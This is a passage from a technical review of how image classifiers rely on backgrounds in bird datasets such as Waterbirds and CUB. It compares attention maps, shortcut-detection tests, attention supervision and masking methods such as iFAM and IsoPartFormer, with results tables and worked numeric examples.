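Learned attention beat equal weights by 4.8 points on the worst group, which is more than the variation between the three runs of each version, so it must have shifted some weight towards useful segments. Equal weights did worse than using the whole picture, so dividing the picture into segments was not enough by itself.

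Eisenberg and colleagues then took 1,000 test pictures and made two altered versions of each. One shows all the segments together, with the rest of the picture filled in with its mean colour. The other shows only what lies outside the segments. The trained classifier treated each altered picture as a single region:

| Input | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
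|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate segments with attention | 97.6% | 70.5% | 77.0% | 98.2% |
| All segments in one picture | 88.7% | 78.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Everything outside the segments | 90.6% | 30.3% | 34.5% | 97.3% |

With separate segments, accuracy was 27 points lower for landbirds on water than for landbirds on land, so the classifier still depended heavily on the background. With all the segments in one picture, the difference fell to 11 points and worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. Accuracy on the two matched groups fell by about nine points, as expected if the classifier had lost a cue that helped it on those groups.

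Eisenberg and colleagues call the combined picture the "foreground union", but it contains every segment that the classifier normally receives, including any that show scenery. The gain therefore probably doesn't come from dropping background segments. The more likely reason is that a separate piece of water has its own feature vector and its own share of the attention, while in the combined picture the same water is only a few pixels beside the bird.

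Softmax attention can give the background a small weight, but not a weight of zero. Suppose a picture shows a landbird on water. The bird segment has a weight of 0.9 and evidence of 1 for "landbird" over "waterbird", while the water segment has a weight of 0.1 and evidence of −10. The total is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so the classifier predicts "waterbird". Equal weights would give a total of −4.5, so attention removes most of the error, but the prediction is still wrong. Without the water segment, the total would be 1 and the prediction would be right. To exclude the background completely, its weight must be exactly zero and the remaining features must contain no information from it. Aniraj and colleagues try to meet both conditions with two-stage classifiers that hide unselected regions from the second stage.

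Even a large shift of a map towards the object may change the dependence on the background only slightly. van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, changed how a vision transformer computes its weights. Their method calculates a second set of weights, A⁻, which is largest for the worst matches, and subtracts it from the usual weights, A⁺:

Ã = max(A⁺ − αA⁻, ε)

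Here α is learned and ε is a tiny positive number. The network then divides the results by their sum so that they total 1 again.

On ImageNet photographs with object outlines, van der Wal and colleagues compared the share of each map's strongest values that fell on the object. At high thresholds, this share was more than 25 percentage points larger with the new method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 83.8%. Accuracy on waterbirds on water hardly changed, so the accuracy gap between the two groups of waterbirds fell from 8.0 to 5.4 points. The classifier probably used the background less, but by much less than the change in its maps would suggest. This comparison is indirect because the researchers measured the maps on ImageNet rather than Waterbirds, and drew them with the gradient-weighted method of Chefer and colleagues.

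### Looking for shortcuts that nobody suspects

Attention maps can help a user detect a shortcut only if they look different when the classifier has one. Maps that always outline the bird are correct for classifiers that use the bird, but they can't help the user find the classifiers that don't. Most work on detecting shortcuts has relied on inspecting individual images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that such inspection assumes people can see the misleading cue.

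Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on classifiers with shortcuts they had planted. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the training pictures of one class, they added a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or blurred the background. To check that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they applied the cue to test pictures it had assigned to other classes and recorded how often it switched to the class trained with that cue. They called a classifier "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

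They then compared heat maps from four gradient-based methods using a measure of visual similarity, which they read as weak from 0.2 to 0.4, moderate from 0.5 to 0.7 and high above 0.75. The ideal map highlights only the tag. These are the ranges over the four methods:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spurious classifier on tagged pictures, compared with the ideal map | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
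| Normal classifier on tagged pictures, compared with the ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Spurious and normal classifiers on untagged pictures, compared with each other | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it. But on the dog photographs, they highlighted it almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it, so highlighting was poor evidence that the classifier relied on the tag. On untagged pictures, the maps of the two classifiers often differed, but a user could not have worked out from them that a tag was the cause. The methods were also poor at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

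Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers with a planted shortcut, the median ratings were:

| Explanation | Participants not told about possible shortcuts | Participants told |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4 | 4 |
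| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which scores concepts chosen by the user | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

The explanations lowered people's confidence somewhat, but the median rating amounted to a rejection only among people who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV. TCAV scores concepts that the user chooses, so it helps detect reliance on a hospital tag only if the user thinks to test for one.

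None of these explanations used attention weights. Bird photographs also differ from tagged X-rays because nearly all of them show some background, so a user who suspects that a classifier relies on water can look for it in any photograph of a gull. The false alarms are more worrying for bird classifiers, because a highlighted patch of water may be no better evidence of reliance than the highlighted tags were.

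### Average maps and worst-group accuracy

Averages over many pictures can be more informative than single maps. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, compare heat maps with bird masks. They first divide each map and each mask by its sum, and then calculate:

score = Σ_i P_i Q_i / Σ_i ((P_i + Q_i)/2)²

P_i and Q_i are the values of the map and the mask at location *i*. The score is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If a bird fills two of the four regions of a picture, a map with values of 0.4 on each bird region and 0.1 on each background region scores 0.98. A map with 0.1 on each bird region and 0.4 on each background region scores 0.38. A uniform map still scores 0.80, so a high score alone does not mean that the map picks out the bird.

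Serianni and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 networks at each of several levels of correlation between bird and background. As the share of training birds on matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, the average score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. They found a similar pattern with EfficientNetV2-S. They describe the proportional decreases in score and accuracy as almost the same, but for ResNet-18 the score fell by 42% and the accuracy by 74%. The score therefore changes in the expected direction but doesn't directly measure how much the background shortcut matters.

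This is still the best evidence here that heat maps can reveal a background shortcut. The maps can also help identify why a classifier fails. For example, a classifier that mislabels landbirds on water may be using the whole background or only a boat, or it may do poorly on birds in flight. Worst-group accuracy is the same in each case, but the maps may differ.

But the maps came from Grad-CAM and convolutional networks, and the researchers averaged them over a test set and had networks with known levels of bias for comparison. Someone with a single classifier and a score of 0.6 could not tell whether that score indicated a worrying level of bias. Serianni and colleagues acknowledge that a map contains only spatial information, so it cannot separate two cues in the same place. It also cannot separate the bird from background information that has entered the features at the bird's location.

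### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured dependence directly and then checked whether attention maps gave the same result. They removed each of a picture's 196 patch tokens in turn before the transformer processed it, and recorded the drop in the probability of the correct class. This is early masking of a single patch. They summarised each picture by comparing patches outside the object's box with patches inside it:

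maximum ratio = largest drop outside / largest drop inside

average ratio = average drop outside / average drop inside

If removing the most important patch inside the box lowers the probability by 0.10 and removing the most important patch outside lowers it by 0.04, the maximum ratio is 0.4. A ratio above 1 suggests that the classifier relies more on something outside the box.

Kang and colleagues applied this to ImageNet pictures and three versions of ViT-B/16, each trained differently. They left out pictures in which the box covered more than 160 patches. On the 26,317 pictures that all three versions classified correctly, the maximum ratio averaged 0.64 for the version trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for the masked autoencoder. The ratio was higher when the object was small, and very high in some pictures with watermarks. A high ratio does not always indicate a shortcut, because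 some boxes left out part of the object or followed a different definition of the class.

They then calculated the same ratios from attention maps, which are much cheaper because they require only one pass through the network. The correlations with the ratios from token removal, on the same correctly classified pictures, were:

| Training of the network | Maximum ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
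| Labels | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| DINO | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.29 | 0.33 |

For the average ratio, attention accounts for about 65% of the variation between pictures in DINO but only 5% in the network trained with labels. Attention maps can therefore be useful for screening one network but nearly useless for another with the same architecture. Grad-CAM did worse, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.33 for the maximum ratio and below 0.1 for the average. Kang and colleagues advise against using attention maps alone to detect shortcuts.

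Token removal is an imperfect standard too. The researchers had no labels showing which pictures involved a shortcut. They also ran a test that added noise to everything inside or outside the object. It agreed with token removal on whether the background mattered more than the object for 60% to 80% of pictures, depending on the network and the ratio. Removing one patch at a time is also likely to underestimate reliance on broad scenery, since the network can still use the remaining patches of sea. Testing a bird classifier therefore requires changing the entire background at once.

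### How to check a suspicious map

Someone who has a bird classifier, its attention maps and masks of the birds can check whether the maps reveal its dependence on the background in four steps:

1. Add up the attention weights on the bird and on the background in a varied set of photographs.
2. Paste each bird into several new scenes, some of the same type as the original and some of another type, and record how the logits change.
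3. Remove the whole background before the network processes the picture, and record the logits again.
4. Compare both effects with the share of attention on the background.

The new scenes of the same type are a control for how much the pasting itself affects the classifier. With more than one scene of each type, a single unusual picture is less likely to determine the result.

For the third step, dropping the background tokens is usually the best choice in a vision transformer. A convolutional network needs something to fill the masked area, and Balasubramanian warns in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) that both the fill and the shape of the mask can affect the result. Aniraj and colleagues (2023) found that masking the background only at test time lowered the accuracy of the frozen ConvNeXt-B on CUB from 88.0% to 77.5%, while the frozen ViT-B lost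 only 1.5 points. Unfamiliar blank areas probably explain much of this loss, though some may come from missing habitat cues. On Waterbird200, the same masking raised the accuracy of ViT-B by more than six points, which is direct evidence that the new backgrounds had been misleading it.

Suppose a gull's attention map puts 95% of the weight on the bird and 5% on the sea. The difference between the "gull" and "tern" logits might change as follows:

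| Version of the picture | "Gull" logit minus "tern" logit |
|---|---:|
| Original photograph | 3.0 |
| Same gull over another sea | 2.8 |
| Same gull in front of a forest | −0.5 |
| Background removed at the input | 1.0 |
| Background weights set to zero in the last layer | 2.9 |

Pasting lowers the difference by only 0.2, but replacing the new sea with forest lowers it by another 3.3 and changes the answer. Compared with no background, the new sea raises the difference by 1.8 and the forest lowers it by 1.5. An engineer who only swapped backgrounds could not tell how much of the change came from losing the sea and how much from adding the forest.

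The last row is an optional check that helps to explain the mismatch. Setting the background weights to zero lowers the score by only 0.1, while removing the background at the input lowers it by 2.0. If the fill did not cause this difference, most of the information about the sea must have moved out of the background patches before the last weighted sum, so the map fails to show a shortcut. If both kinds of removal had a large effect, the more likely problem would be strong evidence multiplied by a small weight.

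If the map had highlighted the sea but neither swapping nor removing it changed the logits much, the engineer would have reason to suspect a false alarm. The engineer could test this further by removing the bird and keeping the sea. If the "gull" logit then fell sharply while the map still highlighted the sea, the sea patches had probably been storing information about the bird.

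## Training attention onto the bird and hiding the rest of the image

An engineer who finds that a classifier relies on the background can try to correct this by retraining it. If the attention map highlights the sea, training can shift it to the gull. This may not be enough, because the prediction can still depend on the scene even when the map covers only the bird. The alternative is to hide the scene from the part of the network that predicts the species.

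### Supervising the map

Attention supervision adds a term to the training loss, the number that training tries to lower. The ordinary loss falls when the classifier gives the correct class a higher probability. The added term compares the network's heat map with a reference mask and falls when the map moves into the mask. Hundal and colleagues use outlines of the object as reference masks in CAMAL. Let H_i be the map's value at location *i*, between 0 and 1, and let M_i be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere:

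α = Σ_i H_i M_i / Σ_i M_i  and  β = Σ_i H_i (1 − M_i) / Σ_i (1 − M_i)

loss = −log p(correct class) + λ(β − α)

α is the map's average value on the object and β its average value everywhere else. The constant λ, which Hundal and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the map counts relative to the label. Suppose a map has values of 0.8 and 0.4 on two regions of a gull and 0.5 and 0.3 on two regions of sea. Then α is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the added term is −0.2. A map with 1 on both gull regions and 0 on the sea would lower it to −1, the minimum.

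Penalising only β would work less well, because a map that is dark everywhere would incur no penalty. When Hundal and colleagues shrank simulated maps inside the object's outline, a penalty on β alone did not change.

CAMAL supervises Grad-CAM maps rather than attention weights, and its tests used breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers, not birds. For a ViT-B/16 on the pet photographs, it raised the overlap between the map and the pet's outline (intersection over union) from 7.9% to 79.9%, but accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. For a ResNet-18 on the same photographs, the overlap rose from 10.8% to 67.2% and accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.2%.

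Faithfulness improved much less than alignment. Averaged over six networks and the three datasets, CAMAL's deletion score was 13.6% lower than with ordinary training and its insertion score was 6.4% higher, both improvements. These scores compare different classifiers, which may also differ in confidence and in how they respond to the black fill.

Hundal and colleagues also trained networks with reference masks derived from CLIP instead of true outlines. The resulting maps overlapped the objects by only 2% to 13%, yet CAMAL was more accurate than these networks in just half of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. Any accuracy gained from supervision therefore did not depend much on whether the map covered the object. None of the three datasets had a planted background shortcut, so the experiments do not show whether CAMAL would reduce reliance on one.

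### Guidance from language and from human gaze

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, did test attention supervision on Waterbirds. Their method, GALS, needs no outlines. Before training, they give CLIP each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a bird" and use Grad-CAM to find the regions that match. This produces a coarse reference map A with values between 0 and 1. They then train a ResNet-50 with this loss:

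loss = −log p(correct class) + λ Σ_i |∂y/∂x_i| (1 − A_i)

The gradient ∂y/∂x_i is the rate at which the network's output *y* changes with pixel *i*, so the penalty is largest when the output is sensitive to pixels that CLIP does not associate with a bird. The gradient is a better target than a heat map over the last layer because it covers every route from a pixel to the output, including routes where background information leaks into the features at the bird's location. But it measures only the effect of tiny changes. A network's output could stay the same when the colour of the sea changes slightly, yet change when a forest replaces the sea.

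GALS raised worst-group accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the version of Waterbirds in which every training background matches the bird, and raised accuracy within groups by about 2 to 7 points on the usual version. When the backgrounds always match, the training images and labels alone don't favor relying on the bird over the background, so the larger gain is good evidence that the supervision shifted some of the network's reliance from the background to the bird. The brightest point of the heat maps also fell in the right region more often.

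Hundal and colleagues found that CLIP's maps were fragmented on images of pets and flowers, and sometimes covered the wrong region. A rough map may still be enough to separate a bird from a forest, but it is less likely to pick out the stripe above a sparrow's eye.

Human gaze could supply that kind of detail. Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, recorded the eye movements of 25 people with no special knowledge of birds. Each person studied photographs of two similar species, then saw another photograph for three seconds and chose which of the two species it showed. Five people viewed each CUB photograph. The researchers turned each fixation into a blurred spot, weighted by the fixation's duration, and combined the spots into a map.

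They used these maps to cut nine crops from the most-viewed areas of each training photograph, and added the crops to the training set rather than adding the maps to the loss. This raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CUB from 85.58% to 88.00%. Crops chosen by Grad-CAM raised it to 87.68%, so most of the gain came from training on close-ups, and human gaze added only about 0.3 points. The background is still a useful cue in ordinary CUB photographs, so higher accuracy on them does not show that the network relied less on the background.

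Gaze did mark informative pixels. Rong and colleagues trained a new network on only the 5% of pixels that people looked at most, and it reached 81% accuracy, compared with about 70% for pixels chosen by the explanation methods. Like other tests that involve retraining, this shows which pixels are informative, but not which ones the original classifier used.

A gaze map also depends on the comparison the viewer was making. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which uses the same recordings, notes that people comparing very similar species tend to look at the distinguishing feature, while their gaze may scatter when the species differ more. Someone who has just compared two gulls with different bills will look at the bill. The resulting gaze map is a reasonable guide to telling those two species apart, but not necessarily to choosing among 200.

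### Whether moving the map moves the dependence

If attention supervision worked by moving the map, then changes in the map and changes in reliance on the background should go together. A method that masks features without any reference mask provides a useful check. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues add small networks to a convolutional classifier that choose which locations to keep at several depths. They learn only from the class labels. At each depth, the classifier multiplies the features by a mask of zeros and ones, then merges the surviving features from the deepest level back towards the shallower ones. (An unrelated pooling method, which appears in comparisons with iFAM, has the same name.)

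For the bird composites, Alshami and colleagues add a penalty of (r − τ)², where r is the share of locations that a mask keeps and τ is a target. The target starts at 100% and falls during training to 25% or 35%. To check the result, they measure the share of a Grad-CAM map that lies on the bird. These are the results for ConvNeXt-tiny:

| Test and measure | No masks | Masks at two depths, 25% | Masks at three depths, 35% |
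|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds without exceptions, worst group | 39.6% | 74.0% | 77.1% |
| Share of map on the bird | 57.2% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Usual Waterbirds, worst group | 81.6% | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Share of map on the bird | 68.3% | 75.0% | 63.0% |
| TravelingBirds, accuracy | 59.5% | 77.4% | 71.5% |
| Share of map on the bird | 74.4% | 85.0% | 72.6% |

On Waterbirds without exceptions, masks at three depths raised worst-group accuracy by 37.5 points, but the share of the map on the bird stayed the same. On the usual version, accuracy rose by 9 points although the share fell by 5. Anyone judging the classifier only by its maps would have concluded that the masks did nothing in the first case and made the problem worse in the second.

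Van der Wal and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. The maps shifted a lot towards objects, but worst-group accuracy rose only slightly. The location of a map is therefore a poor measure of whether a treatment has worked, and a test with changed backgrounds is much better.

Alshami and colleagues say their masks establish a relationship of "what you see causes what you get". This is true of the masked features but not of the pixels, because the masks are applied late, when the features at the gull can already contain information about the sea. In a user study, people preferred the new heat maps in 70.7% of cases, which is evidence that the maps are plausible.

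Attention can also help after training has finished. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) take a trained convolutional network, replace its average pooling with attention pooling, and retrain only the pooling and the head on a small balanced dataset, in which the background does not predict the class.

Their reason is that a plain average mixes features that are still separate on the grid. They show this on pictures that join a photograph of an object to a handwritten digit, where the digit usually goes with the object's class. Swapping either half for another picture's half changes the output, and the object's share of the total effect is:

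share = effect of swapping the object / (effect of swapping the object + effect of swapping the digit)

At single locations, the object's share was often close to 0% or 100%. After averaging across locations, most features depended on both halves. For the final prediction, the object's share was 69.9% after ordinary training, 81.6% when Chew and Wang retrained only the head, and 95.2% when they also trained the attention.

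On Waterbirds, the benefit was much smaller. Accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds was 67.4% with ordinary training, 73.3% with a retrained head, and 74.6% when attention was added to the retrained head. Most of the improvement came from the balanced data. Leakage may be one reason, since a digit is easier to separate from a photograph beside it than a gull is from the sea around it. The backbone was also a small network that started from random parameters, so it may have lacked good bird features for attention to select. When Chew and Wang coloured the digits, which put both cues in the same pixels, attention gave no clear advantage over retraining the head alone.

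### iFAM and the hidden background

Early masking deals with leakage from the background directly, but in the 2023 masking experiment it relied on a segmentation network trained with outlines of the birds. In iFAM, Aniraj and colleagues learn the mask from species labels alone. The system consists of two vision transformers, a selector and a predictor, and classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The selector, which is a PDiscoFormer, processes the whole photograph and divides each patch's weight among K bird parts and the background.
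2. The system assigns each patch to whichever of these has the largest weight. It then merges the bird parts into a binary mask s, with s_i = 1 for a selected patch and 0 for a hidden one.
3. The predictor processes the photograph from the beginning, with all attention to and from hidden patches blocked in every layer.
4. The predictor's classification head names the species.

To block attention, the predictor adds a number M_ij to each score before the softmax:

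A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d + M_ij) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d + M_im)

M_ij is 0 if both patches are selected and −∞ otherwise. Since exp(−∞) is 0, a hidden patch of sea has an attention weight of exactly zero, whatever its features. It cannot add evidence to the answer or change the features of the bird patches.

A binary mask makes training difficult. Training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the loss, but a slight change in the selector's weights usually leaves the rounded mask unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Aniraj and colleagues use the straight-through trick, in which the system computes the prediction with the binary mask but computes the gradients as if it had used the soft weights.

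Suppose there is only one bird part, and a patch of reeds has a weight of 0.7 for that part and 0.3 for the background. The predictor receives the whole patch. If, according to the gradient, including less of the patch would lower the predictor's loss, training adjusts the selector to reduce the 0.7 a little at a time. Once the weight drops below 0.5, the predictor no longer receives the patch.

Aniraj and colleagues trained iFAM on ordinary CUB photographs and removed or changed one component at a time. The versions in this table use four parts except where stated:

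| Version | CUB | Waterbird200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete iFAM | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| No second stage | 89.1% | 76.0% |
| Soft masks | 90.6% | 85.7% |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| No classification loss for the selector | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| Predictor's backbone frozen | 89.1% | 83.7% |

The second stage adds 10 points on new backgrounds. Extra training is unlikely to explain this gain, because even the version with a frozen predictor gains nearly 8 points. Compared with a DINOv2 transformer fine-tuned without masks (91.6% and 68.4%), iFAM scores 1.5 points lower on familiar backgrounds and 17.7 points higher on new ones.

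The bird results hardly support Aniraj and colleagues' further conclusion that binary masks are necessary. Soft masks scored only 0.4 points lower than binary masks on Waterbird200 and slightly higher on CUB. The difference was larger on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the animals' surroundings mislead the classifier. Worst-group accuracy there was 88.6% with binary masks and 86.3% with soft ones. Binary masks do guarantee that no evidence from the hidden regions reaches the classifier. Soft masks cannot guarantee this, because strong evidence can still have an effect when multiplied by a small weight.

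The part-shaping losses are PDiscoFormer's penalties, which favour connected parts that recur from bird to bird. Without them, accuracy on Waterbird200 fell to 80.2%. That version also had one part instead of four, which could explain some of the drop.

On Waterbirds, iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 95.8% for a fine-tuned DINOv2 without masks, a difference of about eight pictures. Early masking with correct outlines scored 97.2%, while late masking with the same outlines scored 84.0%. On ImageNet-9, which separates the methods better, the background gap was 5.3 points for PDiscoFormer and 2.4 for iFAM, each with one part.

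### Removing parts and patches after training

Each of the selector's parts covers the same kind of thing across pictures, so a person can inspect a few pictures and remove a part that covers the wrong thing. When the selector had eight parts on MetaShift, one consistently covered indoor furnishings, which often appear behind cats. Hiding that part in every picture raised iFAM's worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7% without retraining. Aniraj and colleagues can also automate the choice of which part to remove by leaving out each one in turn on a validation set.

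The same step helped PDiscoFormer less, raising its worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 76.8%. The smaller gain is consistent with leakage, because dropping the furnishings part at the end leaves any information about it in the features of the other parts.

A selector can also mistake an unfamiliar object for part of a bird. On Waterbird200, the mask sometimes includes objects from the pasted scenes. For each part, Aniraj and colleagues record how far the features of the training patches lie from the part's prototype. At test time, they hide any patch whose features lie farther from the prototype than those of 97% of the training patches. With 16 parts, this raised accuracy on Waterbird200 from 86.2% to 87.3%, and the overlap between mask and bird from 70.2% to 72.9%. On Waterbirds, the same threshold lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points, while a threshold of 99% raised it by 0.4. The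 gains are small, but the method needs no labels for the new backgrounds.

### IsoPartFormer and isolated parts

iFAM prevents information in hidden patches from reaching the predictor's features, but the bird's own patches still exchange information. A heat map over the predictor's last layer could therefore still credit the beak with evidence from the wing. IsoPartFormer, which Tomczyk and colleagues published together with their isolation audit, separates the parts as well.

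The model first finds the bird using features from a pretrained transformer, crops the photograph around it and divides the bird into six parts. These steps require no part labels or outlines. The model then runs each part separately through a large vision transformer, with a separate class token and registers for each part. It shifts the position information so that every part appears at the centre of the grid. To account for combinations, it also passes the tokens of each of the 15 pairs of parts together through the last four of the transformer's 40 layers.

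Each species has a learned prototype for every part and every pair, and the logit is a sum of similarities to these prototypes:

part term = s · w_k · (cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1)

pair term = (s′ / number of pairs) · (cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1)

z_c = sum of all part terms and pair terms

Here f_k describes part *k*, f_uv describes the pair of parts *u* and *v*, and P and Q are the prototypes for species *c*. The weight w_k is the share of the bird that part *k* covers, and s and s′ are learned scales. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match, so every term is zero or negative and measures how badly a part fits the species.

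Suppose s is 20 and the head covers 0.3 of the bird. If the cosine is 0.9 for the gull's head prototype and 0.7 for the tern's, the head's terms are 20 × 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.6 for gull and −1.8 for tern. The head therefore raises the gull's score relative to the tern's by 1.2. For display, Tomczyk and colleagues subtract the average term of the three next-best species from the term of the predicted one, so the displayed values add up exactly to the predicted species' lead over the average score of those three.

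IsoPartFormer classified 91.9% of the CUB test photographs correctly, compared with 92.6% for the same model with full attention. With the smaller ViT-B backbone, the scores were 90.7% and 92.2%. On photographs of aircraft, isolation lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the large backbone. On CUB, isolation reduces accuracy slightly and greatly improves faithfulness. The contribution that the model assigns to each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured effect of removing that part.

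Part of that agreement follows from the design. The researchers removed a part's tokens, which deletes that part's terms and cannot change the evidence for any other part. The correlation is below 1 mainly because the displayed contribution splits each pair term equally between two parts, whereas removing either part deletes the whole term. In a harder test, which replaced a part's pixels with the average colour, the correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.31 for the version with full attention.

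The pair terms raise accuracy from 90.8% to 91.9%, and this gain does not depend on attention between the two parts. When Tomczyk and colleagues blocked that attention, accuracy was still 91.8% in a comparison over two training runs. The benefit apparently comes from checking two appearances together, for example a dark head and a pale wing, against a prototype for that combination.

Tomczyk and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 33 people, who saw explanations from four methods. In one task, they had to pick the correct species from four candidates. In another measure, they had to anticipate the model's decision:

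| Explanation | Correct species picked | Model's decision anticipated |
|---|---:|---:|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |

Each participant completed three trials per method in each task, which gave 99 answers per method per task, so IsoPartFormer's lead over Grad-CAM in picking the species was three answers. The researchers report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02). IsoPartFormer also showed matching parts from a training photograph, which may have helped people whether or not the contributions were faithful. The study is therefore weak evidence that faithfulness itself helped the participants, though it is a reason to run a larger study.

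### When the mask gives away the answer

The selector still receives the whole image, so its choice of patches could carry information about the background to the predictor. For example, a selector that uses the sea in the background to identify gulls could keep the left half of every gull and the right half of every tern. The predictor could then learn to name the species from which half it received, and its answer would depend on the sea even though every visible pixel showed a bird. Aniraj and colleagues cite earlier work that found this problem in systems where a selector and a predictor are trained together with a classification loss.

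The part-shaping losses make such a code harder to learn, because they require connected parts that appear consistently across pictures, but they do not rule it out. The outline of the mask can also carry legitimate information, such as the length of a bill, so a predictor that uses the outline is not necessarily relying on such a code.

Tomczyk and colleagues tested whether their own model could identify species from the shape and position of the parts alone. They painted every part with the average colour but kept its shape and position. Predictions from the model's part terms were right for 0.7% of 2,000 photographs, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. The version with full attention was right for 37.5%, probably because it could combine the parts into a silhouette and use the surroundings. Isolation removes most of this information because each part passes through the network alone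 and at the same central position. iFAM's predictor receives all the selected patches in their original positions, so it could use the silhouette. Painting over those patches would help test whether it does.

### Remaining background, cost and lost context

The background can also mislead a selector that isn't signalling anything. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the background of 200 correctly classified photographs with the same area of another CUB photograph. None of IsoPartFormer's predictions changed when they kept the original mask and parts, but 21.5% changed when the system had to find the bird again, compared with 18.5% for the version with full attention. The new background moved the crop in 95% of the photographs. Some of these backgrounds must have contained pieces of another bird, which would confuse a system that looks for birds, so ordinary scenery might do less harm. The guarantee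 covers only the classifier, which runs after something else has found the bird.

The masks also let some background through. On CUB, IsoPartFormer's masks contain 96% of the bird on average, but only 81% of the area inside them is bird. In some of the worst cases, the mask around a hummingbird includes the feeder or flower it is drinking from, and a feeder is the kind of object that can become a shortcut. iFAM's masks are less accurate on Waterbird200, where their overlap with the bird (intersection over union) is 64% with four parts and 70% with sixteen. Both versions classify about 86% of the pictures correctly, so the more accurate masks barely change the result.

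Running two transformers roughly doubles the computation, but after training the predictor can reduce this by skipping the hidden patches. Aniraj and colleagues estimate that if a bird covers 30% of the picture, iFAM needs about 22.8 billion operations, compared with 17.5 billion for a single ViT-B. IsoPartFormer needs 3.5 times as much computation as one pass through its large backbone, mostly because of the networks that find the bird and its parts. CAMAL adds no computation after training, but it lengthened training by more than 50% for most of the networks tested.

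Finally, hiding the background can remove useful information. On PASCAL VOC, which contains everyday objects, isolation lowered IsoPartFormer's accuracy from 95.8% to 93.6%, and Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that the missing surroundings partly explain its disadvantage on such datasets. Similarly, hiding the reeds behind a sparrow removes a useful clue in places where the species is still found among reeds.
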